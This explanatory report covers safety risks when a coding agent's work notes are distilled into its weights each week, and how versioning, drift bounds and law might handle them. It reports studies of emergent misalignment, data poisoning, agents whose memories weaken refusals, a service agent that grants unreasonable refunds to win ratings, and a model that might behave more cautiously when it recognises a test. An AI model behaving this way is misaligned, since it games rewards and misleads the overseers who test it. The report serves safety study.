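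The original model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of test questions and the teacher to 83.3%. After on-policy training, the student's rate was 67.2%, or 24.5% when the practice tasks were mathematics problems. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which kind of misbehaviour the student learns, and that the practice data affects how much of it the student learns. With a well-behaved teacher, the same methods brought misbehaving students back to nearly the original rate.

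Askin and colleagues had changed the teacher's weights in this experiment, whereas the coding agent's teacher and student start the weekly run identical except that the teacher reads the notes. At the start of the run, training can therefore transfer only differences that come from the notes. This makes reviewing the notes far more useful than reviewing the practice answers. But the reviewer still has to predict from a note's wording how it will change a model's behaviour.

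### Narrow faults with broad effects

Such predictions can be badly wrong. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational.

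Wang and colleagues got the same result with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked how to make money fast, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for reviewers to spot.

The damage can also spread to subjects a company would not think to test. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that an open model trained on wrong career advice misbehaved most often on questions about safety and harm, but also on questions about its worldview and everyday relationships.

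Screening out openly harmful answers does not prevent this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on medical, legal and security advice that had been filtered to remove overtly harmful and dangerous responses. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. *Position* (2026) found rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on unusual aesthetic and scatological preferences, with no malicious content. An AI judge scored those answers, so some of the ones counted as misaligned may only be odd.

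A coding agent could learn something similar from a reasonable note. Suppose the note lets the agent turn off certificate checks on the test server because the server holds no real data. The teacher's context includes this reason, but the student gets only the task and is trained to turn the checks off. Betley's control experiment suggests that a stated purpose can make training on insecure code harmless, and distillation may remove that purpose. This is an extrapolation, because the control tested explanations that were included in the model's training data.

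Some evidence is reassuring. Vetter and colleagues could not reliably cause emergent misalignment with human-written web pages, even ones about villains and domination, although question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material did cause it. Wang and colleagues found that a small amount of bad data was usually harmless in their tests. With 6,000 examples, broad misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were bad, or 25% of the health examples. Training on 120 examples of secure code then almost completely removed it. However, a model writes both the coding agent's notes and its practice answers, so the company can take little reassurance from the finding about human-written text.

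### True notes that make an agent less safe

The experiments on emergent misalignment use deliberately bad data. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, instead studied agents that collected their own experience. They coined "misevolution" for harmful changes that nobody intended.

One of their tests closely resembles the running example. A coding agent worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies as text, which served as its memory. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code with that memory in its context. The agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the memory to 54.4% with it, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, and the strategies came from fixing ordinary bugs.

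If the company distilled notes like these, it would train the student to match a less cautious teacher. The practice tasks would probably contain no requests for harmful code, which might limit the transfer. But Askin's students learned harmful behaviour from harmless requests, so the company could not rely on harmless tasks to limit it.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its safety collapsed. A reviewer could easily have read the record of that refund, but one checking only for errors would have approved it because it was accurate.

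The researchers then told agents to treat their memories as references instead of rules. The coding agent's refusals rose to 66.9%, still far below the original rate. After distillation, the context contains no notes for such an instruction to refer to. The company could instead give the instruction to the teacher before training, so that the student learns from the teacher's more careful behavior.

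Changing the weights caused a more gradual decline. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks, and safety fell in all of them, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, a much smaller improvement than Wang and colleagues achieved with 120 examples. This may be because Wang's model, GPT-4o, had extensive safety training to recover, while Shao's model was built from one without it.

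*SEABench* (2026), a test of agents that change through experience, recorded 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by such agents (32%) and 833 in the same number of attempts by unchanged agents (24%). The researchers searched for situations likely to cause trouble, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The changed agents also completed more tasks in all but one of the tested combinations of model and type of change, so a company that measured only performance would have seen an improvement.

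*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the underlying problem as developers losing control over what a model generalises from its data. By default, nobody removes the bad lessons from an agent's work experience or adds examples of good conduct. The essay suggests a small amount of training on the model's intended character before deploying each update. The company could add this to its weekly run.

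### Planted data

Outsiders may also try to influence what the agent learns, for instance through bug reports that it reads and summarises. According to the essay, they could do this one item at a time, which is harder to detect than if a filter checked the whole dataset at once.

It is unclear how much planted data this would take. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Souly and colleagues in which a small number of planted samples was enough, however much clean data surrounded them. In *Phantom Transfer*'s own experiments, the proportion mattered more than the number. If the number matters more, reviewers who read a 1% sample will probably miss the planted items, and adding clean notes to the file won't weaken their effect, as it would if the proportion mattered more. The paper also tested eleven ways of screening or rewriting the data, and none reliably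 removed a planted preference.

### What automatic screens add

The notes are well suited to screening because the company can delete a faulty entry before it affects any weights. They also contain only what the agent chose to remember, so a filter has much less to check than if it had to review everything the agent saw. But filters judge a text by its content, so they can miss the kinds of effects on a model found in research on subliminal learning and misevolution.

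Persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025, are meant to predict that effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how they work. While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Engineers describe a trait in words, such as a tendency to flatter, and collect the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector $v$. The score of a training example is then

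$$s=\frac{(h_{\text{example}}-h_{\text{own}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $h_{\text{example}}$ is the average activation on the answer in the data and $h_{\text{own}}$ the average on the answer the model would have given by itself. A high score means that training on the example will probably strengthen the trait.

This screen would hardly work on the coding agent's practice answers. The student wrote them, so at the start of the run $h_{\text{example}}$ and $h_{\text{own}}$ are nearly the same and the score is close to zero, no matter how harmful the notes are. Instead, the company would have to compare the model's activations with and without the notes in its context.

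Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, normally active on the speech of morally questionable characters, that became more active after training in every misaligned model they examined.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) searched a finished model for two hidden preferences, one for owls and one for a soft drink. They had planted both with on-policy context distillation on unrelated text, so this is the closest test of the weekly run's own method. An AI auditor that didn't know the topic questioned the model in 30 separate sessions. The researchers then trained a very small add-on for the parent model to imitate the changed one. The add-on can hold so little that it mostly captures the largest consistent difference between the two models, which makes the preference easier to notice.

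| Screen | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting mentions of the animal from the practice text (Tang and colleagues) | Open references | The preference, which passed through the probabilities |
| Also leaving animal names out of the probabilities (Tang and colleagues) | Most of the transfer | A small part, when teacher and student were the same model |
| AI judge that removes harmful practice answers (Askin and colleagues) | 15–20% of the answers | The student became as misaligned as without the judge |
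| Persona vectors | Some examples that text filters miss | Traits that nobody has described in advance |
| Internal feature (Wang and colleagues) | Training sets with only 5% bad data, when tests of behaviour still showed nothing | Unknown for other faults, since the researchers chose it using models they knew to be misaligned |
| AI auditor (Talaei and colleagues) | The owl preference in 37% of sessions, the drink in 33% | Both preferences in most sessions |
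| The same auditor, using the add-on (Talaei and colleagues) | The owl preference in 70% of sessions, the drink in all | The owl preference in 30% of sessions |

The most successful screens relied on information that a reviewer of the weekly run would lack. Tang and colleagues knew which animal to remove, and Wang and colleagues knew which models had gone wrong. The add-on needs only the parent model, which the company always has. But the researchers had told the auditor to look for preferences, and it might do worse with other kinds of fault.

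### What a reviewer can sign for

Someone who reads the week's notes can confirm that they are accurate as far as the company knows, that they contain no passwords or customer names, and that none of them openly tells the agent to get around a safeguard. This is worth an hour a week. It catches the outdated build command and the note about deleting files without asking, while both are still easy to remove.

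A person who reviews the training data cannot certify what the model will learn from it. More careful reading would not have helped in Shao's experiments, because the harm came from how the agents used the text.

A better check before training is to test the model with the selected notes in its context. If it refuses fewer dangerous requests than without them, the company can delay training and look for the cause. If a single note in a file of 4,000 is responsible, repeatedly testing half of the remaining notes would find it in about 12 tests. If the effect comes from many notes together, as it may have in the coding experiment, this search would fail and the company might have to discard the whole batch.

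Testing the teacher can't detect side effects of the training itself, such as lost skills, because they don't exist until the new weights are made. The company therefore has to test the new model too, even if someone has read and approved every line of the notes.

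## Do separate, tested versions make it an ordinary release?

Testing the new weights protects the company only if it deploys the same model it tested. A weekly schedule can ensure this, because the training run finishes on Sunday, the company tests the result, and the weights then stay the same until the following Sunday, much as with any software release. But unlike ordinary software, each version writes the notes that train the next. Even if every release passes its tests, the company could end up after a year with a model that nobody would have approved at the start.

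### What a version requires

A version's weights must not change while it is in use. It also needs an identifier, so that people can check which weights are running. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file, works well because changing a single weight changes the code. The company should record how it made each version, including the parent version, the teacher, the notes, the practice tasks and the training settings. It has to test the version before use and keep the old weights so that it can restore them.

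Restoring the weights may not be enough, because the notes change too. Suppose engineers discover in week 12 that the agent has been deleting files without asking since the week 9 release. They can restore the week 8 weights in minutes, but the faulty versions have added three weeks of notes to the file, and the next run would distil those notes into the restored model. The company would also have to restore the old notes file, or read the new notes and decide which to keep.

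If the agent keeps reading its notes file while it works, its behaviour can also change with every task, even though its version number stays the same. By Saturday it may be using 15,000 tokens of notes that did not exist during the previous Sunday's tests. The company could let the agent write notes during the week but not read them until the next release. The working agent would then match the tested one, but it might make the same mistake on Friday that it made on Monday.

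### When weights change in use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the alternative to separate versions with CodeBot, an invented coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. An evaluation of one of today's frozen models stays valid until the next version, but a report on CodeBot would soon be out of date.

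CodeBot could go wrong without anyone intending it. It might pick up attack techniques while helping security researchers with legitimate work. It might refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason for their request. It might also learn to recognise a test and behave more cautiously during it.

Weekly versions don't prevent any of these changes, since a single distillation run can teach the same lessons. They only rule out changes between testing and use. The company also has to keep its test sessions out of the agent's notes. Otherwise the agent might record what the tests look like, and distillation would pass that information on to the next version.

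Retraining at fixed intervals can still be continual learning. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), retraining becomes continual learning in practice when each update is limited to prevent forgetting and the changes accumulate. By that standard, a company that trains the same adapter a little further every week is doing continual learning, even if it gives each update a version number.

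Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators of learning systems should study how a system's behaviour changes over time, including which kinds of behaviour it could develop and how likely each is under ordinary or hostile use. Evaluators would put the system in a sandbox, give it long sequences of simulated work, and regularly switch off its learning to test it. They would then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a particular deployed copy will change.

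They write that evaluators would ideally test a system after every step of learning, but that this is infeasible when the system changes often and differently for each user. One company with one new version a week can test each version, so their argument has less force here. The company could still use a sandbox to learn what the agent might be like in a year, which Sunday's test can't show. In the less demanding form, 52 runs would take about nine hours on 16 chips, but simulating the work needed to produce a year of notes would take far longer.

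A few simulations would not prove much. If the company simulated 20 different years and none ended badly, the true chance of a bad year could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that small differences in experience might grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting, or that a system might settle into a pattern that no simulation reached. They suggest limiting how much a system learns before someone checks it, and pausing or reversing its learning when a monitor can no longer predict it. The company could do both by releasing weekly and storing each version's parent.

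### Fifty-two approvals

It is natural to compare each new version with the one it will replace. Suppose the company accepts any version that scores no more than 1% lower on a safety test than the version before, because so small a loss could be chance. If every version loses the full 1%, the score after $n$ versions is

$$S_n=0.99^n\,S_0$$

where $S_0$ is the original model's score. After 52 versions, $0.99^{52}\approx0.59$, so an agent that began by passing 95% of the tests would now pass 56%. Each approval would have followed the rule.

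| Version | Score compared with the week before | Score compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 96% |
| 13 | 99% | 88% |
| 26 | 99% | 77% |
| 52 | 99% | 59% |

This is the worst case the rule allows, and nobody has shown that weekly distillation would cause it. If each weekly change were about 1% and equally likely to be up or down, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical gap after a year would be about 7%. But the changes may tend downwards, as they did when Shao and colleagues tested models trained on self-generated tasks.

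Also comparing every version with the original would catch the decline. With a 5% limit on the total drop, the fifth version would just pass, at 95.1% of the original score, and the sixth would fail, at 94.1%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes rules of this kind, which it calls drift bounds. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation.

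Larger differences are also much easier to measure. If the original answers 90% of the test questions correctly, a 1% loss is a drop of 0.9 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to give each model about 18,000 questions. Detecting a 5% loss would take about 830. Both numbers would be lower if the two models answered the same questions, but the comparison with the original would still need far fewer questions.

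An overall score can hide the loss of one important habit, so the company might set a separate minimum score for asking before deleting files. The original version can also become a poor baseline. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy* uses the term "alignment drift" for a model that stays the same while the standards for safe conduct change. If someone invents a new kind of attack, the company should add it to the tests and run them on the original too, which requires having kept the original's weights.

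Developers can also limit drift during training. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent model trained for a single pass over the data, with a low learning rate and a penalty for differing from a frozen base model. Its developers expect the penalty to limit changes in refusals, but have not rigorously tested this. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) includes a similar penalty in a general formula, but compares the model with its earlier aligned versions. A penalty based only on last week's version would not count drift from earlier weeks.

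A penalty for diverging from the original would also weaken the lessons. If the weekly run added this penalty with a weight of 0.1, the optimal probability for "make" would be about 0.87 instead of the teacher's 0.9, so the agent would still learn the command. But the penalty applies equally to good and bad lessons, so a weight high enough to block a harmful lesson would probably block useful ones too.

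The company could instead start from the original model every week and distil all the selected notes again. Side effects would then not accumulate over 52 training runs, because every version would be one run away from the original. With the usual number of practice answers for each week's notes, the run would take about nine hours on 16 chips by the end of the year, instead of ten minutes. Earlier versions would still have some influence, because they would have written the notes.

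### What weekly testing costs

Automated tests take less computation than the training. Running the agent through 5,000 test scenarios of 10,000 tokens each would use about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, half as many as the less demanding form of the training run. The engineers' time costs more than that computation, and some tests can't be run weekly. Experts testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, question it with increasingly sophisticated requests and then write a report.

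A sensible schedule would be automated tests every week and expert tests a few times a year, or whenever the weekly results change too much. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that some developers may not try to imitate months of real experience in their tests, hoping that results from ordinary tests will still apply.

The problem grows if each customer gets its own version. A provider making weekly versions for 1,000 customers would make 52,000 a year. If a person spent one hour on each, the work would occupy about 29 people full-time. The provider could test a sample, but the versions would come from different notes, so it would learn little about a hospital's version by testing a payroll company's.

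The cost of running so many versions may limit their number. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 fully uses its chips only when generating more than 2,400 answers at once from the same weights. An individual with a private set of weights might pay over 100 times as much for computation. Large companies have enough traffic to avoid most of this penalty. The penalty may not apply to small adapters, because many of them can share one base model. A provider could therefore afford to run thousands of versions without being able to afford to test them.

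### Safety training no longer comes last

Late in training, developers usually teach a model when to refuse and how to treat people. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety measures, since no later training disturbs their effect. Weekly distillation removes this advantage, because after the first run the agent's most recent training is on a file of notes about fixing bugs.

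Separate versions let the company put safety training back at the end of the training process. The character training that the essay suggests before each redeployment would come after distillation and before the tests. The tests have to come last because character training also changes the weights and could weaken what the agent has just learned about the codebase.

A small amount of this extra training may not be enough, since it worked far better for Wang and colleagues than for Shao and colleagues. The company would also need test questions that differ clearly from the character training. Otherwise, the agent could score well on the tests without behaving any better at work.

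Repeating the training, rather than doing it once, lets a company keep up with changes in the behaviour it intends. *Beyond Static Models* points out that intended behaviour changes because rules change and people discover new failures, and that rerunning the whole process for each correction is impractical. A company with a weekly slot for character training could correct a new fault within days.

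### When does the law treat an update as a new product?

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market or in service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. In a conformity assessment, the provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. *Recital 128* exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them at the start.

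This test depends more on whether the provider planned for a change than on whether the change is released as a separate version. A numbered release could therefore require a new assessment if it went beyond the plan, and a system whose weights change all day could stay within its original assessment if the plan covered the full range of changes.

The coding agent is probably not high-risk, because writing software for a company is not one of the listed uses. It would be high-risk if the company also used it to rank job applicants. The company could then describe the weekly distillation in the first assessment, including the kinds of notes it would use, the tests and the lowest acceptable scores. Updates within those limits would need no new assessment. If the company wrote only that the agent would learn from its work, the plan would hardly meet the condition.

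*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, treats a hiring tool that a company regularly retrains on recent applications as a borderline case, because its accuracy for different demographic groups may shift. The paper also lists distillation among the changes that could alter a system's risks. Another example involves four hospital systems that pass results to one another. An update to the first is within its planned limits, but its new risk scores disrupt two others tuned to the old scores. A company could have the same problem if its automatic code reviewer was set up for last month's version of its coding agent.

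The law firm Arthur Cox reports that an agreement in May 2026 delayed these duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment from August 2026 to December 2027.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's life. If the provider of the coding agent's model ran the distillation, a year of weekly updates would count as one model, not 52. The provider would have to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model was powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, assess that risk continuously. The Commission accepts a mixture of constant monitoring and more thorough periodic checks, similar to the weekly and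 occasional tests described above.

A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original training used 10²⁴ operations, the more demanding form of the weekly run would take over 15 years to reach that limit, even if all the runs were counted together. A lower limit applies when the company can't find out or estimate the original figure. For a model without systemic risk, the same runs would pass that lower limit in about a year and a half. Even then, the company's duties would cover only its own modification, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

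The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. The 6,000 examples that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned were a tiny fraction of its original training. The JRC, the Commission's research service, describes a more direct approach of comparing the two models' abilities or individual answers. For the coding agent, this would again raise the question of whether to compare the new version with last week's or with the original.

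The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers plan changes to medical devices in advance. When a company seeks approval for a device, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The coding agent needs no such plan because it is not a medical device. If it were, weekly distillation would be hard to include in a plan, because under the FDA's guidance a plan should contain specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and nobody knows months ahead what the agent will note down.

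California's 2025 law SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The coding agent's model would reach that figure only after training on over 300 trillion tokens, so the law almost certainly does not apply to it. The law also doesn't treat purely internal use as a release.

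The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a frontier model qualifies. A large developer that updated its model every week and compared each version only with the previous one might never have to publish another report, no matter how much the model had changed since the last report.

### Release reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

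In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes one review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before the model's public release. The earlier review is more relevant to an agent that works only inside the company, since the agent may never be released publicly.

Internal agents may also be the ones that change most. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that developers will mostly use agents without firm limits on their learning internally, and release fixed snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly. Customers would then get something like an ordinary release, while the developer's staff would work with an agent that had changed since its last test.

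In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. If a lab applied this wait to weekly versions, its researchers would always work with a model two versions old, which would slow the loop without stopping it. If only major releases counted as new models, the lab could make small updates for a year without waiting.

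Such delays will do more commercial harm if models start to learn mainly from use. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. A model that learned from its customers' work would have lost four months of training, and a competitor with a weaker model could have used that time to catch up.

### Fixed products or regular inspections

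In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) doubts that rules written for finished products will suit models that change in use. Wilf-Townsend notes that the EU's AI Act and SB 53 both use training computation to decide which models to regulate. Training computation is a weaker guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps learning after release. An audit done before release is also less informative in that case, and there could eventually be at least as many different models as users.

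Most of these doubts are weaker for numbered versions. An auditor can test this week's coding agent as easily as any other model, and can measure the computation used to produce it. The doubts apply in full when every customer has a separate version, because the number of models to test then grows with the number of customers, even if none of the models changes between tests.

Wilf-Townsend also asks who should be liable. A developer might train a model not to discriminate, another company might adapt it for insurers, and an insurance agent might then unintentionally teach it to discriminate through everyday use. The insurance agent caused the change but was probably the least able to foresee it. If the fault appeared suddenly, stored versions would help, because testing about six of a year's 52 would be enough to find the first one with the fault, and the record would show who supplied the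 data. If the model drifted slowly, there may be no clear first version, and the responsibility would lie with whoever chose the approval rule.

Patel favors monthly or quarterly inspections of the provider over a single decisive check. If a provider updates its model every day, no distinct moment separates training from deployment, and Patel thinks it unwise to write that moment into law. A provider that released numbered versions would still have such a moment, but it would come too often for an outside inspector to attend each time.

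The interval between inspections then matters. Four or five versions of the coding agent would appear between monthly visits, and 13 between quarterly ones. If each version scored 1% lower on the safety test than the one before, the agent's score could be down 12% by the quarterly inspection, and people would have been using the lower-scoring versions for weeks. With daily updates, about 90 versions would appear between quarterly visits, so the inspector would have to rely largely on the provider's own tests.

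## Where could a line be drawn that holds in practice?

A rule about agents that learn can go wrong by stopping harmless training or by allowing dangerous training. It can also be impossible to check. Five candidates are worth comparing:

- An agent's weights may not change because of its own experience.
- A training run may not exceed a set amount of computation.
- A person must start every training run.
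- An update may not raise a model's measured abilities by more than a set amount.
- An update is legal if a person decided to deploy it, someone reviewed the notes behind it, and it is a separate, tested version.

These rules give different answers in five borderline cases. In the first, a company distils its employee handbook, a fixed text that people wrote, into a model once. In the second, a provider's script trains an adapter every week on notes from one payroll customer's agent. In the third, a company's script turns a coding agent's notes into a trained cache every night. In the fourth, a model changes its weights while it reads and drops the changes when the session ends. In the fifth, engineers at an AI lab train a successor model on a week of notes from 500 agents that do AI research. Any of these could go wrong, but only the fifth resembles what the drafters of the bans fear.

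### A cache that someone has trained

When a language model reads a text, its attention layers compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on this one, and the value is what they get from it. Programs keep these numbers in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cache grows with the text and soon fills the chip's memory. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) reports that the peak output of an eight-billion-parameter model on one chip falls by a factor of 77 when the context grows from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

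They train a much shorter cache instead, which they first fill with the keys and values from the opening of the text. The model then generates questions and answers about one chunk of the text after another, and training adjusts the cache until the model answers with the cache alone as it would with the chunk in its context. This is context distillation, except that training changes only the cache, not the model's weights. On average, the trained caches matched the quality of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. Training one took about 30 minutes on a server with eight H100 chips, which is roughly as much computation as the coding agent's weekly run.

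It is hard to say whether this counts as changing weights. Eyuboglu and colleagues call the result both a cache and "a small set of parameters". A program can load it exactly as it would an ordinary cache, which the model produces just by reading. Under Article II of the MIRI treaty, making the cache probably counts as a training run, because it optimises numbers that direct information through the network. But the article's list of frontier methods leaves out those that "do not change the parameters of a trained model", and making the cache leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The company could therefore be carrying out a training run by a method that the treaty's research restrictions do not cover.

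A trained cache has some safety advantages. As Eyuboglu and colleagues made adapters larger, the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, but with caches of similar size it fell only to 54.3%. A company can also stop loading a cache and still have the original model, unchanged.

Combining caches is riskier. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained a separate cache for each of 20 patient records. The model answered 73.6% of questions correctly with only the right cache loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, which is not much better than guessing among five options. Training the caches together raised accuracy with all 20 loaded to 77.8%. A company that made a new cache every week and tested each one alone could easily miss such a failure, and a year's 52 caches would form 1,326 pairs to test.

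### Weights that change during a session

In test-time training, changing the weights is part of reading. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. To retain anything earlier, the model tries to predict each token of the text as it reads. After every 1,000 tokens, it adjusts some of its weights to improve those predictions:

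$$W_{\text{after}}=W_{\text{before}}-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{t\in B}\nabla E_t(W_{\text{before}})$$

Here $W_{\text{before}}$ and $W_{\text{after}}$ are the weights before and after the adjustment, $B$ is the batch of $n$ tokens the model has just read, and $E_t$ is the error in predicting token $t$. The gradient $\nabla E_t$ shows how the error changes with each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change. Extra fixed layers next to them are meant to protect what the model already knew. When the model writes a long answer, it also trains on its own words each time they fill a batch. For each new text, the model starts again from the original weights.

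At three billion parameters, the model made as good use of longer texts as one with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. This is still research on small models, and those in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) have at most 1.3 billion parameters.

If the coding agent worked this way, it would change its weights about 200 times while reading its notes file. Under *Article II*, each reading would be a training run, though far too small to report. An agent with ordinary attention could read the same file without any training. At the end of the session, both agents would lose what they had read.

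Even the word "training" is partly a matter of description here. Suppose a layer stores its memory in a table of numbers, $S$, which should return the value $v$ when multiplied by the key $k$. One training step on the squared error $\lVert Sk-v\rVert^2$ changes the table to

$$S_{\text{new}}=S-2\eta\,(Sk-v)\,k^\top$$

DeltaNet, an alternative to attention, updates its memory in the same way while reading, except for how it sets the step size. Tandon and colleagues credit earlier work with finding the connection. Engineers usually call $S$ the layer's state and don't describe reading as training. A ban on weight changes could therefore apply to this calculation when $S$ is called weights but not when it is called state.

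A better boundary would cover numbers that an optimisation process has changed and that the agent uses again in later sessions. This would include full weights, adapters and trained caches. It would exclude test-time training and DeltaNet's memory unless someone saved the results. Saving them takes only a copy command, so an inspector would have to check what the company stores as well as what it runs.

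### How the rules do on the five cases

In the table, the computing limit is the treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² operations, and the limit on gains applies to tests of AI research ability.

| Case | No learning from own experience | Computing limit | Human start | Limit on gains | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company handbook | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Payroll customer's adapter | Harmless but caught | Allowed | Harmless but caught | Allowed | Allowed |
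| Trained cache | Unclear | Allowed | Harmless but caught | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weights that change within a session | Harmless but caught | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Harmless but caught |
| AI lab's successor model | Unclear | Risky but missed | Risky but missed | Caught, if the tests work | Risky but missed |

A ban on learning from an agent's own experience would cover the payroll adapter but may not cover the successor, since the successor is a new model and other agents wrote the notes. Removing the word "own" would cover the successor too, but it would also ban Cursor's frequent updates from user sessions and much other training on records of product use.

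No computing limit can separate these cases, because the computation needed depends on the length of the text, not its subject. Distilling a handbook as long as the coding agent's notes file, with the same number of practice answers, takes as much computation as the agent's weekly run. At that rate, distilling the notes of 500 research agents would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, half the reporting threshold. The lab would have to report a run that used notes from more than about 1,000 agents, and the treaty would ban one that used notes from more than about 10,000. But the lab could get under either limit by selecting fewer notes.

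Requiring a person to start every run stops the two scheduled scripts, while the lab only needs an engineer to press a button.

The limit on gains is the only rule that clearly covers the successor, but its result depends heavily on the baseline used. In Ye and colleagues' box-pushing puzzles, the distilled model scored 44.5 points more than the original model alone, but only 5.5 points more than the original with the lessons in its context. A ten-point limit would therefore ban the update under the first comparison and allow it under the second. Neither comparison has much to do with danger, so the limit should apply to gains in AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that there is still no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Gains can also be measured only after training, so this rule can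 stop a lab from using a model but not from making it.

The conditions fit the ordinary cases well. They would need an exemption for weights that the program discards after a session, since nobody can approve and test 200 sets of weights while an agent reads one file. But a careful lab could meet every condition and still build a much better AI researcher. Reading a week of notes from 500 agents would take about ten full-time staff, which a large lab could afford. Reviews and tests protect mainly against accidents, but many of the drafters are worried about how fast AI could improve.

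The best option is probably to apply the conditions to every trained change that lasts beyond a session, and to add a limit on gains for models that are already good at AI research. The payroll provider would spend about an hour a week reading the customer's notes and would run its usual tests. The lab would also have to measure how much better its successor was at AI research than a fixed earlier model, so that small gains could not add up unnoticed.

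### What an inspector could see

Inspectors could enforce any of these rules much more easily on large runs than on small ones. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network.

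Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the line by accident. Scher and colleagues think finding sites with 10,000 chips is probably feasible. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that finding sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They also calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit for new models.

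But the limit for post-training is ten times lower, and the same 16 chips could reach it in 73 days. They could train the lab's successor in less than four days. A single server with eight H100s could do the coding agent's weekly run in about 20 minutes. None of these machines would have to be in a declared facility.

The treaty provides for "chip-use verification" inside declared facilities. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, require the operator to declare every job, and rerun some of the jobs to check the declarations. They could also limit the speed of the links between chips, because training currently needs much faster links than inference does. Slower links would hinder a large training run spread over many servers but do little against one that fits inside a single server.

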